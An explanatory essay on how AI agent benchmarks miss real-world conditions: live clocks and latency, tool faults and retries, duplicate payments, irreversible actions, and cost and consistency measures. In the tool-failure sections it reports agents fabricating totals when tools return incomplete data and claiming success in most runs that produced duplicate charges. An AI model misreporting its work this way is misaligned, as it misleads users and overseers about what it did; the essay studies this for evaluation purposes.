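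A model also needs more than speed to do well under a live clock. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 42.7% of tasks at high effort, although it took about 4 seconds per decision. GPT-Realtime-2 took 2.2 seconds per decision at high effort but completed 9.3% of tasks.

Tang and colleagues had a language model read the live runs and assign each failure one main cause. Of the 2,326 failures it labelled, it attributed 19% to reasoning for too long and 9% to missing a change in the environment, which can happen to a fast agent too. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol closed bookings for a cancelled cruise, and an update then reopened them. The agent received the new screen six seconds later, waited another ten seconds and moved on without closing the bookings again.

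### People under the same clock

Tang and colleagues also recruited 27 people, who made five attempts at each task with a mouse and keyboard. On web tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52.2% of the time and people 7.3%. In games, people succeeded 72.0% of the time and the best agent 31.7%. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds.

The game results fit the idea that agents lose because they are slow, but the web results are harder to interpret. Although participants could read the instructions for as long as they liked before starting, they had no experience with the tasks, and Tang and colleagues suggest that they needed more time to understand unfamiliar rules. Someone who does this work every day might do much better. The deadlines may also be tighter than on real websites, since few businesses could run a site on which 93% of attempts fail.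 If so, the live scores on web tasks would understate how well agents perform on real sites.

### Slow models can lose their lead

Pan and colleagues' RealtimeBench, which is unrelated to Tang and colleagues' Realtime-Bench, has 180 tasks in six types of game, with 10 tasks of each type reserved for the final test. Agents read text descriptions of the game and choose from a list of legal actions. Scores measure progress from 0 to 100.

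The main comparison is between GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that takes about 19 seconds to respond, and Jev, a model that picks from a list of options in about half a second without writing any text.

| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | Jev, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, live | Jev, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.2 | 29.3 | 6.2 | 21.8 |
| Snake | 42.7 | 39.7 | 0.1 | 15.0 |
| Tetris | 57.1 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 17.7 |
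| Temple (obstacle running) | 43.9 | 25.7 | 0.6 | 10.9 |
| River (steering and shooting) | 38.0 | 41.6 | 0.1 | 8.6 |
| Bird (flying through gaps) | 33.2 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| Average | 43.9 | 28.3 | 1.51 | 13.51 |

GPT-6.1-sol wins five of the six paused games and loses all six live ones. In Tetris, a piece falls one row every 200 to 450 milliseconds, and GPT-6.1-sol's median response took 31 seconds, enough time for a piece to fall about 70 rows. Judged by its paused scores alone, the model would look like a good choice for live play, even though it is obviously too slow.

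*Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, Mao et al., 2025) reports a similar reversal in a simulator where agents rescue objects from fires, floods and storms. The simulator runs at 30 frames per second, so the disaster advanced 30 frames for every second an agent spent deciding. In the fire scenarios, Claude 3.7 Sonnet saved 77% of the objects' value without delay and 10% with it. GPT-3.5, a much older and faster model, fell only from 65% to 44% and moved into first place. A simple rule-based agent that decides almost instantly went from 33% to 35%. Across all scenarios with delay, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had time for an average of four actions, GPT-3.5 for 11 and the rule-based agent for 26.

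The size of these drops also depends on what the agent does while the model thinks. In Pan and colleagues' games, the last command stays active, so Mario keeps running, while Zheng and colleagues' rescuer stands still. In *ROAR*, the character follows each command for one step of the game, then stands still until the next command arrives.

This rule probably explains part of the results in *ROAR*. On its cooperative level, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.78 when the game waited for its response, 0.13 with 250-millisecond steps and 0.04 with 40-millisecond steps. Its typical response took 3.2 seconds, so its character acted in about one of every 13 steps when they lasted 250 milliseconds and one of every 80 when they lasted 40. A "walk forward" command that lasted until the next command would probably have helped a lot. A scripted bot, which responds almost instantly, scored 0.33 or 0.34 in all three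 conditions.

Delay can also raise a score when agents compete. Two small models did slightly better in *ROAR*'s competitive matches under the live clock, probably because their stronger opponents played worse. A higher score in such a match doesn't mean that a model handles delay well.

### Will faster servers solve the problem?

A live score may measure a company's servers as much as its model, and it will soon be out of date as servers get faster. The token clock partly addresses this by fixing the speed at which every model writes. Tang and colleagues also varied that speed for models with low reasoning effort.

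| Model, low effort | 32 tokens per second | 64 | 128 | Paused clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 44% | 56% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 22% | 24% | 58% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 54% | 58% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26% | 34% | 32% | 42% |

These results largely support the objection. At 128 tokens per second, three of the four models came within six points of their paused scores. But the experiment covered only low effort, and at 64 tokens per second, Opus and Gemini both lost more points at high effort. Some models would also need to be much more than twice as fast. GPT-6.1-sol's median response in Snake took 14 seconds, so it would have to be 21 times faster to answer within one move.

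A test that simulates delay using a model's typical speed can also miss occasional long delays. Chen and colleagues' real-time mode, for example, advances the environment by each model's median latency at every decision. In Pan and colleagues' Mario tests, MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed had a median latency of 0.88 seconds, but one response in 20 took at least 13.6 seconds, and a single delay that long could end the game.

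For someone choosing an agent today, the live score on the service they plan to use is still the most relevant. It should be reported with the date, provider and range of latencies, so that readers can tell when it no longer applies.

Developers can also reduce the effect of delay without faster servers. In three games, Wen and colleagues tested an agent that plans at length before acting. Its average score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 when they cut the time per step from 32,000 tokens to 4,000. They then paired the slow planner with a fast model that reads the planner's unfinished reasoning and acts on time. The combined agent's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58. The two designs score about the same when there is plenty of time, so a paused test would give a developer no reason to build the second one.

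Pan and colleagues instead used GPT-6.1-sol between games to study Jev's failures, practise in paused games and write instructions for Jev. After two rounds, Jev's live score rose from 13.51 to 24.19.

Extra software around a model can make it perform worse when the game doesn't wait for it. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a memory and several reasoning steps, which raised its typical latency from 3.2 to 5.9 seconds. These additions clearly improved its cooperative play when the game waited. They helped only slightly when the game advanced every 250 milliseconds, and made it play worse than the plain model when the game advanced every 40 milliseconds.

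### Which tasks have a clock

Many valuable tasks don't require the agent to act quickly. An agent fixing a bug usually works on its own copy of the code, which stays the same whether the model thinks for two seconds or 20 minutes, so pausing the clock makes the test very little less realistic. Tang and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which late actions cause failure, so readers can't use their drops of 46 and 56 points to discount scores on SWE-bench, tau-bench or any other benchmark.

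Two of Tang and colleagues' design criteria also help identify tasks with a clock. The environment must change on its own, and success must depend on when the agent acts. Auctions, ticket sales, driving and stopping a cyberattack in progress meet both. A deadline can also matter when the environment doesn't change on its own. In the speed versions of Hex and Go that Muppidi and colleagues used, the board stays the same while the player thinks, but thinking uses up the player's remaining time. A limit on the total time for a task is similar, though it is mainly a budget constraint.

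How much delay matters depends on the agent's speed relative to the pace of change. Suppose that an important change, such as another customer taking the last seat, is equally likely at every moment and happens after T seconds on average. If the action age is A seconds, then:

chance that the change comes first = 1 − e^(−A/T)

An agent can be fast enough for one booking site and too slow for another. If the last seat on a quiet flight sells after an hour on average, an agent that takes two minutes loses it about 3% of the time. If a concert seat sells after 10 seconds on average, even an agent that takes four seconds loses it 33% of the time.

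An evaluator who doesn't know how fast the environment changes can speed up the clock and see whether the score changes. Pan and colleagues did this at 1.5 times and twice the normal speed. Jev's score in Snake fell from 15.0 to 2.5 and then 1.7, so timing clearly matters there. In Mario it fell only from 21.8 to 19.1 and then 17.4. If a score stays the same at several times the normal speed, the result from the paused test is probably safe to use for that task.

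This check works only if the test environment contains the changes that happen in real use. Speeding up the clock in tau-bench's airline tasks would have no effect, because no other customers book seats while the agent works. The evaluator would first have to simulate customers who book seats about as quickly as real ones do.

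## Actions that fail, repeat or cannot be undone

An agent that acts in time can still fail because the tool doesn't do what the agent asked. In tau-bench's airline tasks, a valid call to change a booking always goes through, and the reply always gives the correct result. Every task also starts from a fresh copy of the database, as if mistakes could always be undone without effort or loss. In a real reservation system, any one of these assumptions can fail while the others hold.

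### Twenty calls at a 10% failure rate

Suppose a task needs 20 tool calls and each call independently fails 10% of the time. If the agent gives up after the first failure, its chance of finishing is:

0.9²⁰ = 12%

If it retries each failed call once, a call fails only when both attempts do, which happens 1% of the time. The chance of finishing is then:

0.99²⁰ = 82%

The second result depends on the retry having a 90% chance of success regardless of why the first attempt failed. That may be true after a brief network fault, but a missing permission will block the retry too. If retries always work for half of the failures and never for the other half, the chance of finishing is 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

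The agent also has to choose the right response to an error. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) distinguishes temporary errors, where the agent should repeat the call, from errors where it should correct the call and errors where it should stop and tell the user. In its tests of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, five repeated the call after at most 37% of temporary errors. In the example above, an agent that retried 37% of its failed calls would finish 25% of its runs.

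The harness also affects how well models recover from errors. When Woo and colleagues restated the error in a new user message with advice on what to do, success in one benchmark's cases with visible errors rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. The same change had no measurable effect on a second benchmark.

Researchers study such failures by deliberately causing chosen failures in a test and recording how the agent responds, a method called fault injection. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple form of it, in which agents fill gaps in a timetable or shopping plan while the harness randomly rejects tool calls at a rate of 0%, 10% or 30%. In an experiment with one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on course timetables only, a 10% rejection rate noticeably lowered scores at every task length and difficulty, and a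 30% rate lowered them further.

Qwen took an average of 156 steps per task across the benchmark's main tests. If every rejection had ended the run, almost no run would have finished at a rejection rate of 0.1, and scores could not have fallen much further at 0.3. The agent must therefore have recovered from many rejections. Recovering was relatively easy because a rejected call changed nothing and was safe to repeat.

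### When a retry pays twice

Suppose the airline customer owes a $60 fare difference. The agent sends the payment and the airline charges the card, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees a timeout, assumes the payment failed and pays again, so the customer pays $120 in total.

An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Assigning a passenger to seat 14C is idempotent, but charging a card $60 is not, because a second charge takes another $60. A service can make a charge safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent sends with the request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result without charging again.

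Without a key, the airline may have to refund the second charge. A refund is an example of compensation, a later action that makes up for an earlier one without fully restoring the previous state. The customer may still have gone without the money for a week or paid an overdraft fee.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) compared an agent that retried without checking with one whose software checked whether the action had taken effect before retrying. Both used Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google model. At the highest fault level, a call had a 35% chance of timing out after the request was sent, and could return outdated information, finish only partly or conflict with another change. The table shows the results at that level, with 25 runs for each combination of task and method.

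| Task and method | Task success | Runs with a repeated action |
|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer, retry only | 64% | 72% |
| Activate a customer, check first | 100% | 20% |
| Record an invoice, retry only | 96% | 76% |
| Record an invoice, check first | 100% | 20% |

Activating a customer required sending exactly one welcome message, so sending a duplicate could make an agent fail the task. On the invoice task, success rates were almost the same, although the retry-only agent repeated an action in three-quarters of its runs. A grader that checks only the final records can miss these duplicates.

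The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the added software, because the retry-only agent was told not to check. Stronger models often check without special software. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on simulated billing, email, ticketing and other services, and recorded every action that took effect. The models were instructed to perform each action exactly once. When an action succeeded but its confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of cases.

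Checking works less well if the original request is still in transit, because the agent finds no payment and sends another, and then both arrive. The same six models duplicated the action in 56% of these cases. When the network delivered a request twice, they duplicated the action in 74% of cases, since they received no error. The table gives duplicate rates for six of the nine models. Its first column combines lost confirmations, misleading error messages and half-finished batches.

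| Model | An immediate check can reveal what happened | Request still on its way | Request delivered twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both completed every task in which the failed request never took effect. They differed greatly when requests arrived late, and a test with only the first kind of failure would have missed that difference.

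Li also proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem of late requests. To complete the task within ten minutes whenever the original payment is lost for good, an agent must send a second payment within that time. If the original payment is only delayed by an hour, the agent sees the same timeout and the same empty payment record, so it again sends a second payment and the customer pays twice.

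Waiting helps if the longest possible delay is short and known. When requests arrived 90 seconds late, software that waited 120 seconds before checking performed the action exactly once in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited an hour did so in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes.

Idempotency keys were much more effective. When every service that needed keys accepted them, agents used them in 98% of runs, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that omitted the key at first or changed it for the retry. When software automatically retried failed calls without telling the model, the share of runs that performed each required action exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Many programs retry this way by default, so an evaluator should check whether the harness does.

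In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so asking it whether it succeeded would usually not reveal the duplicate.

### Separating competence from recovery

A low score in a test with faults doesn't show that an agent recovers badly, because it might have failed the task anyway. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, therefore ran each task in pairs, once without a fault and once with one, under the same random seed. They calculated recovery only from the pairs in which the run without a fault succeeded:

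recovery rate = pairs that succeed both with and without the fault / pairs that succeed without it

The main experiment tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, on 12 business workflows, such as renewing a subscription or copying files. In every faulted run, an action took effect but its confirmation was lost. The agents succeeded in 2,406 of 2,880 runs without a fault (83.5%). In 1,124 of those 2,406 cases, they also succeeded in the paired run with the fault, an average recovery rate of 46.7% across three recovery methods. Under the simplest method, which repeated a failed call up to three times, 53.3% of runs produced a duplicate.

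Newer models did no better under the same simple retry rule. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 succeeded in 81% and 77% of fault-free runs, but their recovery rates were 21% and 22%. These results are weak evidence of the models' judgement, because the harness decided when to retry. By contrast, Li found that strong models usually check before retrying when the decision is theirs.

Recovery also depended heavily on the services. In five workflows with no protection against repeated requests, the retry rule produced a duplicate every time. When Sah and colleagues added protection to all 12 workflows, the newer models' recovery rate rose to 97%. A different selection of services could have produced a very different average, so 46.7% is a poor estimate of how often agents recover in general.

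Recovery also depended on when the fault occurred. With the newer models and simple retries, the recovery rate was 78% when the fault came before the action took effect and 21% when it came afterwards. The rate was zero when the fault interrupted an action halfway, though the researchers could test this on only four workflows. An interrupted file upload, for example, can leave pieces behind that make the next attempt fail. Benchmarks such as AgentCE-Bench, which only reject calls before they take effect, test the easiest of these cases.

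### Failures without an error message

A tool can also fail silently, returning a result that looks normal but is wrong or incomplete. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to add up revenue from a table. The tool returned only half the rows, and the agent confidently reported a total of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

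One study tested four models on 30 tasks with nine types of fault, using real files and databases. A language model compared each final answer with the correct one. An answer counted as fabricated if the agent presented wrong or unsupported values as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent reported a problem or gave no result.

| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
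| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Claude Haiku was correct almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often. A score that counts only successes would make them look similar, but a user can deal with a reported problem much more easily than with a wrong total.

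Agents fabricated answers in 38% of runs when data was incomplete and in 15% when the system denied permission. To check that the returned content caused the difference, Kaynar and colleagues changed only what the same failing call returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35% of runs with misleading partial data and 16% with an explicit refusal. Telling agents never to invent values reduced fabrication overall but did not help with incomplete data, probably because they hadn't noticed that anything was missing.

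*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether agents notice tool failures, using the standard and reasoning versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. In each faulted run, a tool failed once, either with an error message or by returning a plausible wrong value. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and 58.8% of those with a wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of comparable cases where the call had worked, so some of the 58.8% may not reflect real detection.

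Reasoning versions detected faults less often than the standard versions, by 9.3 points, though they changed their next action more often. An instruction to check every result did not improve detection in the two Claude models that received it.

Despite these differences in detection, most faults had little clear effect on the final state of the environment. Kraishan counted a run with a fault as recovered if it ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. But two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. The match rate was about 60% for runs with timeouts, changed parameter names or wrong values, which is within normal variation. Only removing a tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%. An evaluator who compared one run with a fault to one without could easily have blamed the fault for differences that also occur between fault-free runs.

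Kraishan's result for wrong values is consistent with the high rate of fabrication that Kaynar and colleagues found. The wrong values changed what the agent read, while the underlying data stayed correct, so an agent can leave a booking database in the right state and still tell the customer the wrong departure time. To catch this, a benchmark has to grade what the agent tells the user as well as the final state.

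### What an agent can undo

An agent that notices its mistake may still be unable to reverse it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes. The airline examples here are illustrative.

| Class | What recovery requires | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Looking up a booking |
| R1, restorable | Restoring a saved earlier state | Editing a private note after saving the old text |
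| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Buying a ticket that the airline will cancel for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Locking a customer's account so that only staff can reopen it |
| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Emailing a passport number to a stranger |

An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if someone saved all of it, the agent has permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A backup therefore can't reverse the disclosure of the passport number.

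Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use a similar system that has four classes but no separate class for actions that are hard to recover from. They use "idempotent" more narrowly than usual, for actions that don't change the outside world, such as reading a file. They argue that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with the user's wishes, no planning method can avoid having to compensate for it. This follows directly from their definitions and applies only after the action. An agent can avoid the need for compensation by asking first, and a benchmark should reward it for doing so.

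Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use. They rated 333 as changing nothing (R0) and 115 as having irreversible effects (R4), so more than half of the 203 tools that change anything were rated irreversible. These ratings are drafts. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were higher.

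A tool's name is often not enough to determine its class. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and a person then changed it. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the person's changes in all eight cases. A benchmark in which nobody else uses the files would count the same restore as a perfect recovery.

### Charging for irreversible errors

A success rate treats an unfinished task and a disastrous one alike, since both score 0. To tell them apart, an evaluator can subtract the cost of errors:

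net value = successes × value of a success − sum over error types of (number of errors × cost per error)

The cost of a compensable error includes the refund or cancellation fee and the time needed to arrange it. The cost of an irreversible error is the full lasting loss. Suppose two agents each handle 100 booking changes, and each completed change is worth $10.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
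| Completed changes | 90 | 80 |
| Value of completed changes | $900 | $800 |
| Duplicate charges, $5 each to put right | 4, costing $20 | 2, costing $10 |
| Wrongly cancelled tickets, $400 each with no way to restore them | 3, costing $1,200 | 0 |
| Net value | −$320 | $790 |

Agent A has the higher success rate but loses money. It would be worth more than Agent B only if a wrongly cancelled ticket cost less than $30.

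Rare errors make such scores uncertain. If Agent B makes no irreversible errors in 100 independent tasks, its true error rate could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level. At $400 per error, that would cost an average of $1,200 per 100 tasks, more than its apparent net value. To show that the agent is safe, an evaluator would need many more tasks, or tasks designed to trigger such errors.

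There is also no agreed way to weigh some losses against completed tasks. An airline may decide that no number of completed bookings makes up for a leaked passport number. In that case, the evaluator can report irreversible errors separately or set a maximum rate for them that applies whatever the agent's success rate.

### Are injected faults any more realistic than perfect tools?

Researchers who inject faults also choose how often they occur, and a 30% rejection rate may be as unrealistic as a rate of zero. Sigdel and Baral (2026) acknowledge that the faults in *ToolMisuseBench* are synthetic and that it does not model how network delays vary or how reliable different services are. They tested three scripted programs instead of language models, and each succeeded on 25% of tasks. The programs completed about half of the tasks with timeouts or changed interfaces, but none with rate limits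 or authorization failures. Their overall score therefore depended largely on the mix of faults, and would have roughly doubled on a benchmark with only timeouts.

The objection is strong against using such a score as a forecast. It is weaker against measurements of what an agent does after a particular fault, because these can be useful even if the fault is rare. An evaluator can combine them with data from real services:

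expected loss per task = sum over fault types of (average number of faults per task × average loss per fault)

Fault injection estimates the loss per fault, but estimating total losses also requires knowing how often faults occur in real use. Suppose one payment in 1,000 times out while the request is still on its way. At the 56% duplicate rate Li measured, 100,000 payments would produce about 56 duplicates. If one payment in 20,000 timed out this way, there would be about three.

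Measured failure rates would also show how much retries matter. In the 20-call example, an agent that never retries finishes 12% of runs when each call fails 10% of the time, but 82% at a 1% failure rate and 98% at 0.1%. Sah and colleagues recorded that the connection to the model's provider needed a retry in 0.28% of runs. That figure covers only the service that runs the model, and booking or payment tools may fail much more or less often.

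Average failure rates would not be enough to simulate failures realistically, because failures often come in clusters. If a service is down for ten minutes, an immediate retry will probably fail too, but a retry after a brief network fault may succeed. An evaluator would also need to know how long outages last, how often a second attempt succeeds and how late delayed requests can arrive.

Some benchmarks already use live services, including MCP-Atlas, which Woo and colleagues mention. Its tasks run on production servers that return real rate limits and interface errors. But two agents tested at different times may face different failures, which makes their scores harder to compare. An evaluator could instead record a service's faults for several weeks and replay them in the test, so that every agent faces the same realistic mix. Silent failures would still be missing, because the service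 logs those calls as successes. To include them, someone would have to check a sample of the replies against an independent source.

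## Money, computing resources and repeated attempts

An agent that keeps trying after a failure uses more tokens, machine time and money. A success rate leaves all of these out, so a developer can often raise it just by spending more. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving each task. The harness gives it up to eight attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them succeeds. Its score is then:

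1 − 0.7⁸ = 94%

With up to eight attempts per task, a weaker agent beats one that solves 90% of tasks with a single attempt. The weaker agent makes 3.1 attempts per task on average if it stops at the first success, and eight if the harness runs them all at once. A leaderboard that shows only the two scores would rank the weaker agent first.

### At least one success, or success every time

Two measures describe repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed, and Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it to measure consistency. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then:

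pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

If an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds (pass@8) is 1 − 0.1⁸, or 99.999999%, while the chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

In practice, evaluators run each task n times, count the c successes, and average these estimates over all tasks:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

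pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For example, four attempts form six possible pairs. If three of the four attempts succeed, three pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 50%. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%.

An agent's average success rate doesn't determine its pass@k or pass^k. An agent that always solves the same 90% of tasks and never solves the rest scores 90% on both, whatever the value of k. In Yao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of attempts at tau-bench's retail tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If it had the same 61% chance of success on each task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have solved some tasks much more reliably than others.

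Newer models still differ widely in consistency. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and solved 47.5% of tasks all 20 times. Kimi-K3's success rate per attempt was nine points lower, at 57.4%, but the share of tasks it solved all 20 times was 30 points lower, at 17.6%. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of tasks at least once but only 10.9% all 20 times.

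### Recognizing the good attempt

Pass@k describes real use only if the user can tell which attempt succeeded. Yao and colleagues consider pass@k suitable for programming tasks with good tests and propose pass^k for work such as customer service.

Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, measured how much of pass@k a user could obtain in practice. A Qwen model wrote five programs for each LiveCodeBench problem, and Hu tested several methods for picking a correct one.

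| How the program was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| First program written | 72.3% |
| A model from another family chose | 74.3% |
| Tests written by the model itself | 75.0% |
| A model from the same family chose | 75.8% |
| Public tests supplied with the problem | 80.5% |
| Any correct program counts (pass@5) | 84.1% |

Choosing a program with public tests gained 8.1 of the 11.7 points between the first program and pass@5, while choosing with the model's own tests gained only 2.7. When the first program was correct and the model from the same family was asked to choose, it replaced that program with a wrong one 4.7% of the time. For a user without good tests, 76% is a much better forecast than 84%.

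Failed attempts must also do no harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the usual estimates of both measures are valid when earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. In real use, a failed attempt may already have charged the customer for the wrong ticket.

Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, matters more to an airline's manager than to a customer with one request, who cares about the chance that one attempt succeeds. If eight customers make the same request, pass^8 is the chance that all eight get the right result.

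### Accuracy and cost on one chart

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for reporting accuracy and cost together. They tested three complex agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. When a program failed the example tests, LDB debugged it, Reflexion wrote down what had gone wrong before trying again, and LATS explored alternative solutions.

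Kapoor and colleagues compared these agents with a simple method they called warming. It calls a model up to five times, stopping when a program passes the example tests, and gradually raises the temperature, which makes the model's output more random. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the best elaborate agent. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more.

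"AI Agents That Matter" concludes that researchers should control for cost even if they only want to know which design is better, because a gain from extra attempts can otherwise look like a gain from planning or reflection. It recommends plotting accuracy against cost to find the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no other agent significantly beats on both measures.

HumanEval suited simple retries because the program could stop once its code passed the example tests. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that elaborate designs may help more on harder programming tasks, but their argument for reporting cost doesn't depend on simple retries performing better.

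Someone choosing an agent for a product needs the cost in dollars, but researchers comparing models may prefer a measure such as computing power, because prices change and large companies can offer lower ones. Publishing token counts along with the price and date serves both groups, since readers can recalculate the cost later.

The cost of a benchmark run depends on the number of tokens used as well as the price per token. On its leaderboard run for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. Sonnet's run would be cheaper only if its tokens cost less than a third as much as Opus's.

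### The same model in a different harness

The harness also affects token use. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, for 300 runs in total. They divided all the tokens used, including those from failed runs, by the number of tasks solved.

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus, solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5, solved | Tokens per solved task |
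|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, while success rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points. With only 50 tasks, most of those differences could be due to chance.

The factor of 40 may reflect differences in how tokens were counted as much as differences in token use. Goose's total for Qwen averages about 750 tokens per turn. A harness normally resends its instructions and the conversation so far at every turn, which would take far more than that, so Goose's count probably omits much of the repeated text. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the likely causes. OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode, whose tokens they counted the same way, differed by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8.

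In a stronger comparison, Liu and Han (2026, *What Does a Harness Buy?*) ran seven models in the Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent harnesses. They repeated many of the runs and calculated costs for five of the models from list prices. On 45 hard bug-fixing tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share that changed when the same harness was run again.

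The most expensive harness cost 8% more per attempt than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. Over two runs with GLM, Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts at 4.28 yuan per solved task, while OpenCode succeeded in 36 at 1.36 yuan. OpenCode was the cheapest harness here, although it used the most tokens in Vats and Golev's study.

Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But a harness that sends fewer tokens per step can still use more in total if the model takes more steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps while Claude Code took 104, and mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three harnesses.

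Providers also discount repeated text. DeepSeek charges 3.3% of its normal input price for it, while GLM's provider charges 28.7%. So a large difference in tokens can become a much smaller difference in money, and a cost ratio measured on one model is a poor guide to the ratio on another.

### How much memory should an agent get?

Computing resources can affect the success rate as well as the cost. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each of its 89 tasks. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* described running the benchmark with the same model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from exactly the recommended amounts to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting.

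Under the strictest setting, the system shut down a task's container, the isolated environment in which the agent works, as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory. Even a brief spike in memory use could end a run, and infrastructure errors stopped 5.8% of runs. With limits at three times the recommended amounts, the error rate fell to 2.1%, but the success rate did not clearly change because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway.

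Above that level, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6, so preventing crashes can't explain all the extra successes. Agents could now install large software packages or run tests that needed a lot of memory.

In one task, for example, agents must fit a statistical model. Some start by installing a standard set of data-analysis packages, which uses up all the memory under a tight limit before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools and need much less memory. Both approaches can succeed under a generous limit, but a tight one favours the second.

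The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Five times the baseline memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount and a higher limit at which the system stops the run, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than random variation. It advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points until evaluators document and match their resource settings.

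The right setting depends on the use. A developer whose agent runs on a small rented server needs the score under a tight limit, while one with a large workstation can reasonably use the score under a looser limit.

### Time limits and slow agents

Time limits have a similar effect, even on tasks where nothing changes while the agent works. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 19 combinations of model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on a repaired version, 2.1. More than half of the failed runs on 2.1 had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% in Claude Code. For the weakest agents, timeouts were more common than wrong answers.

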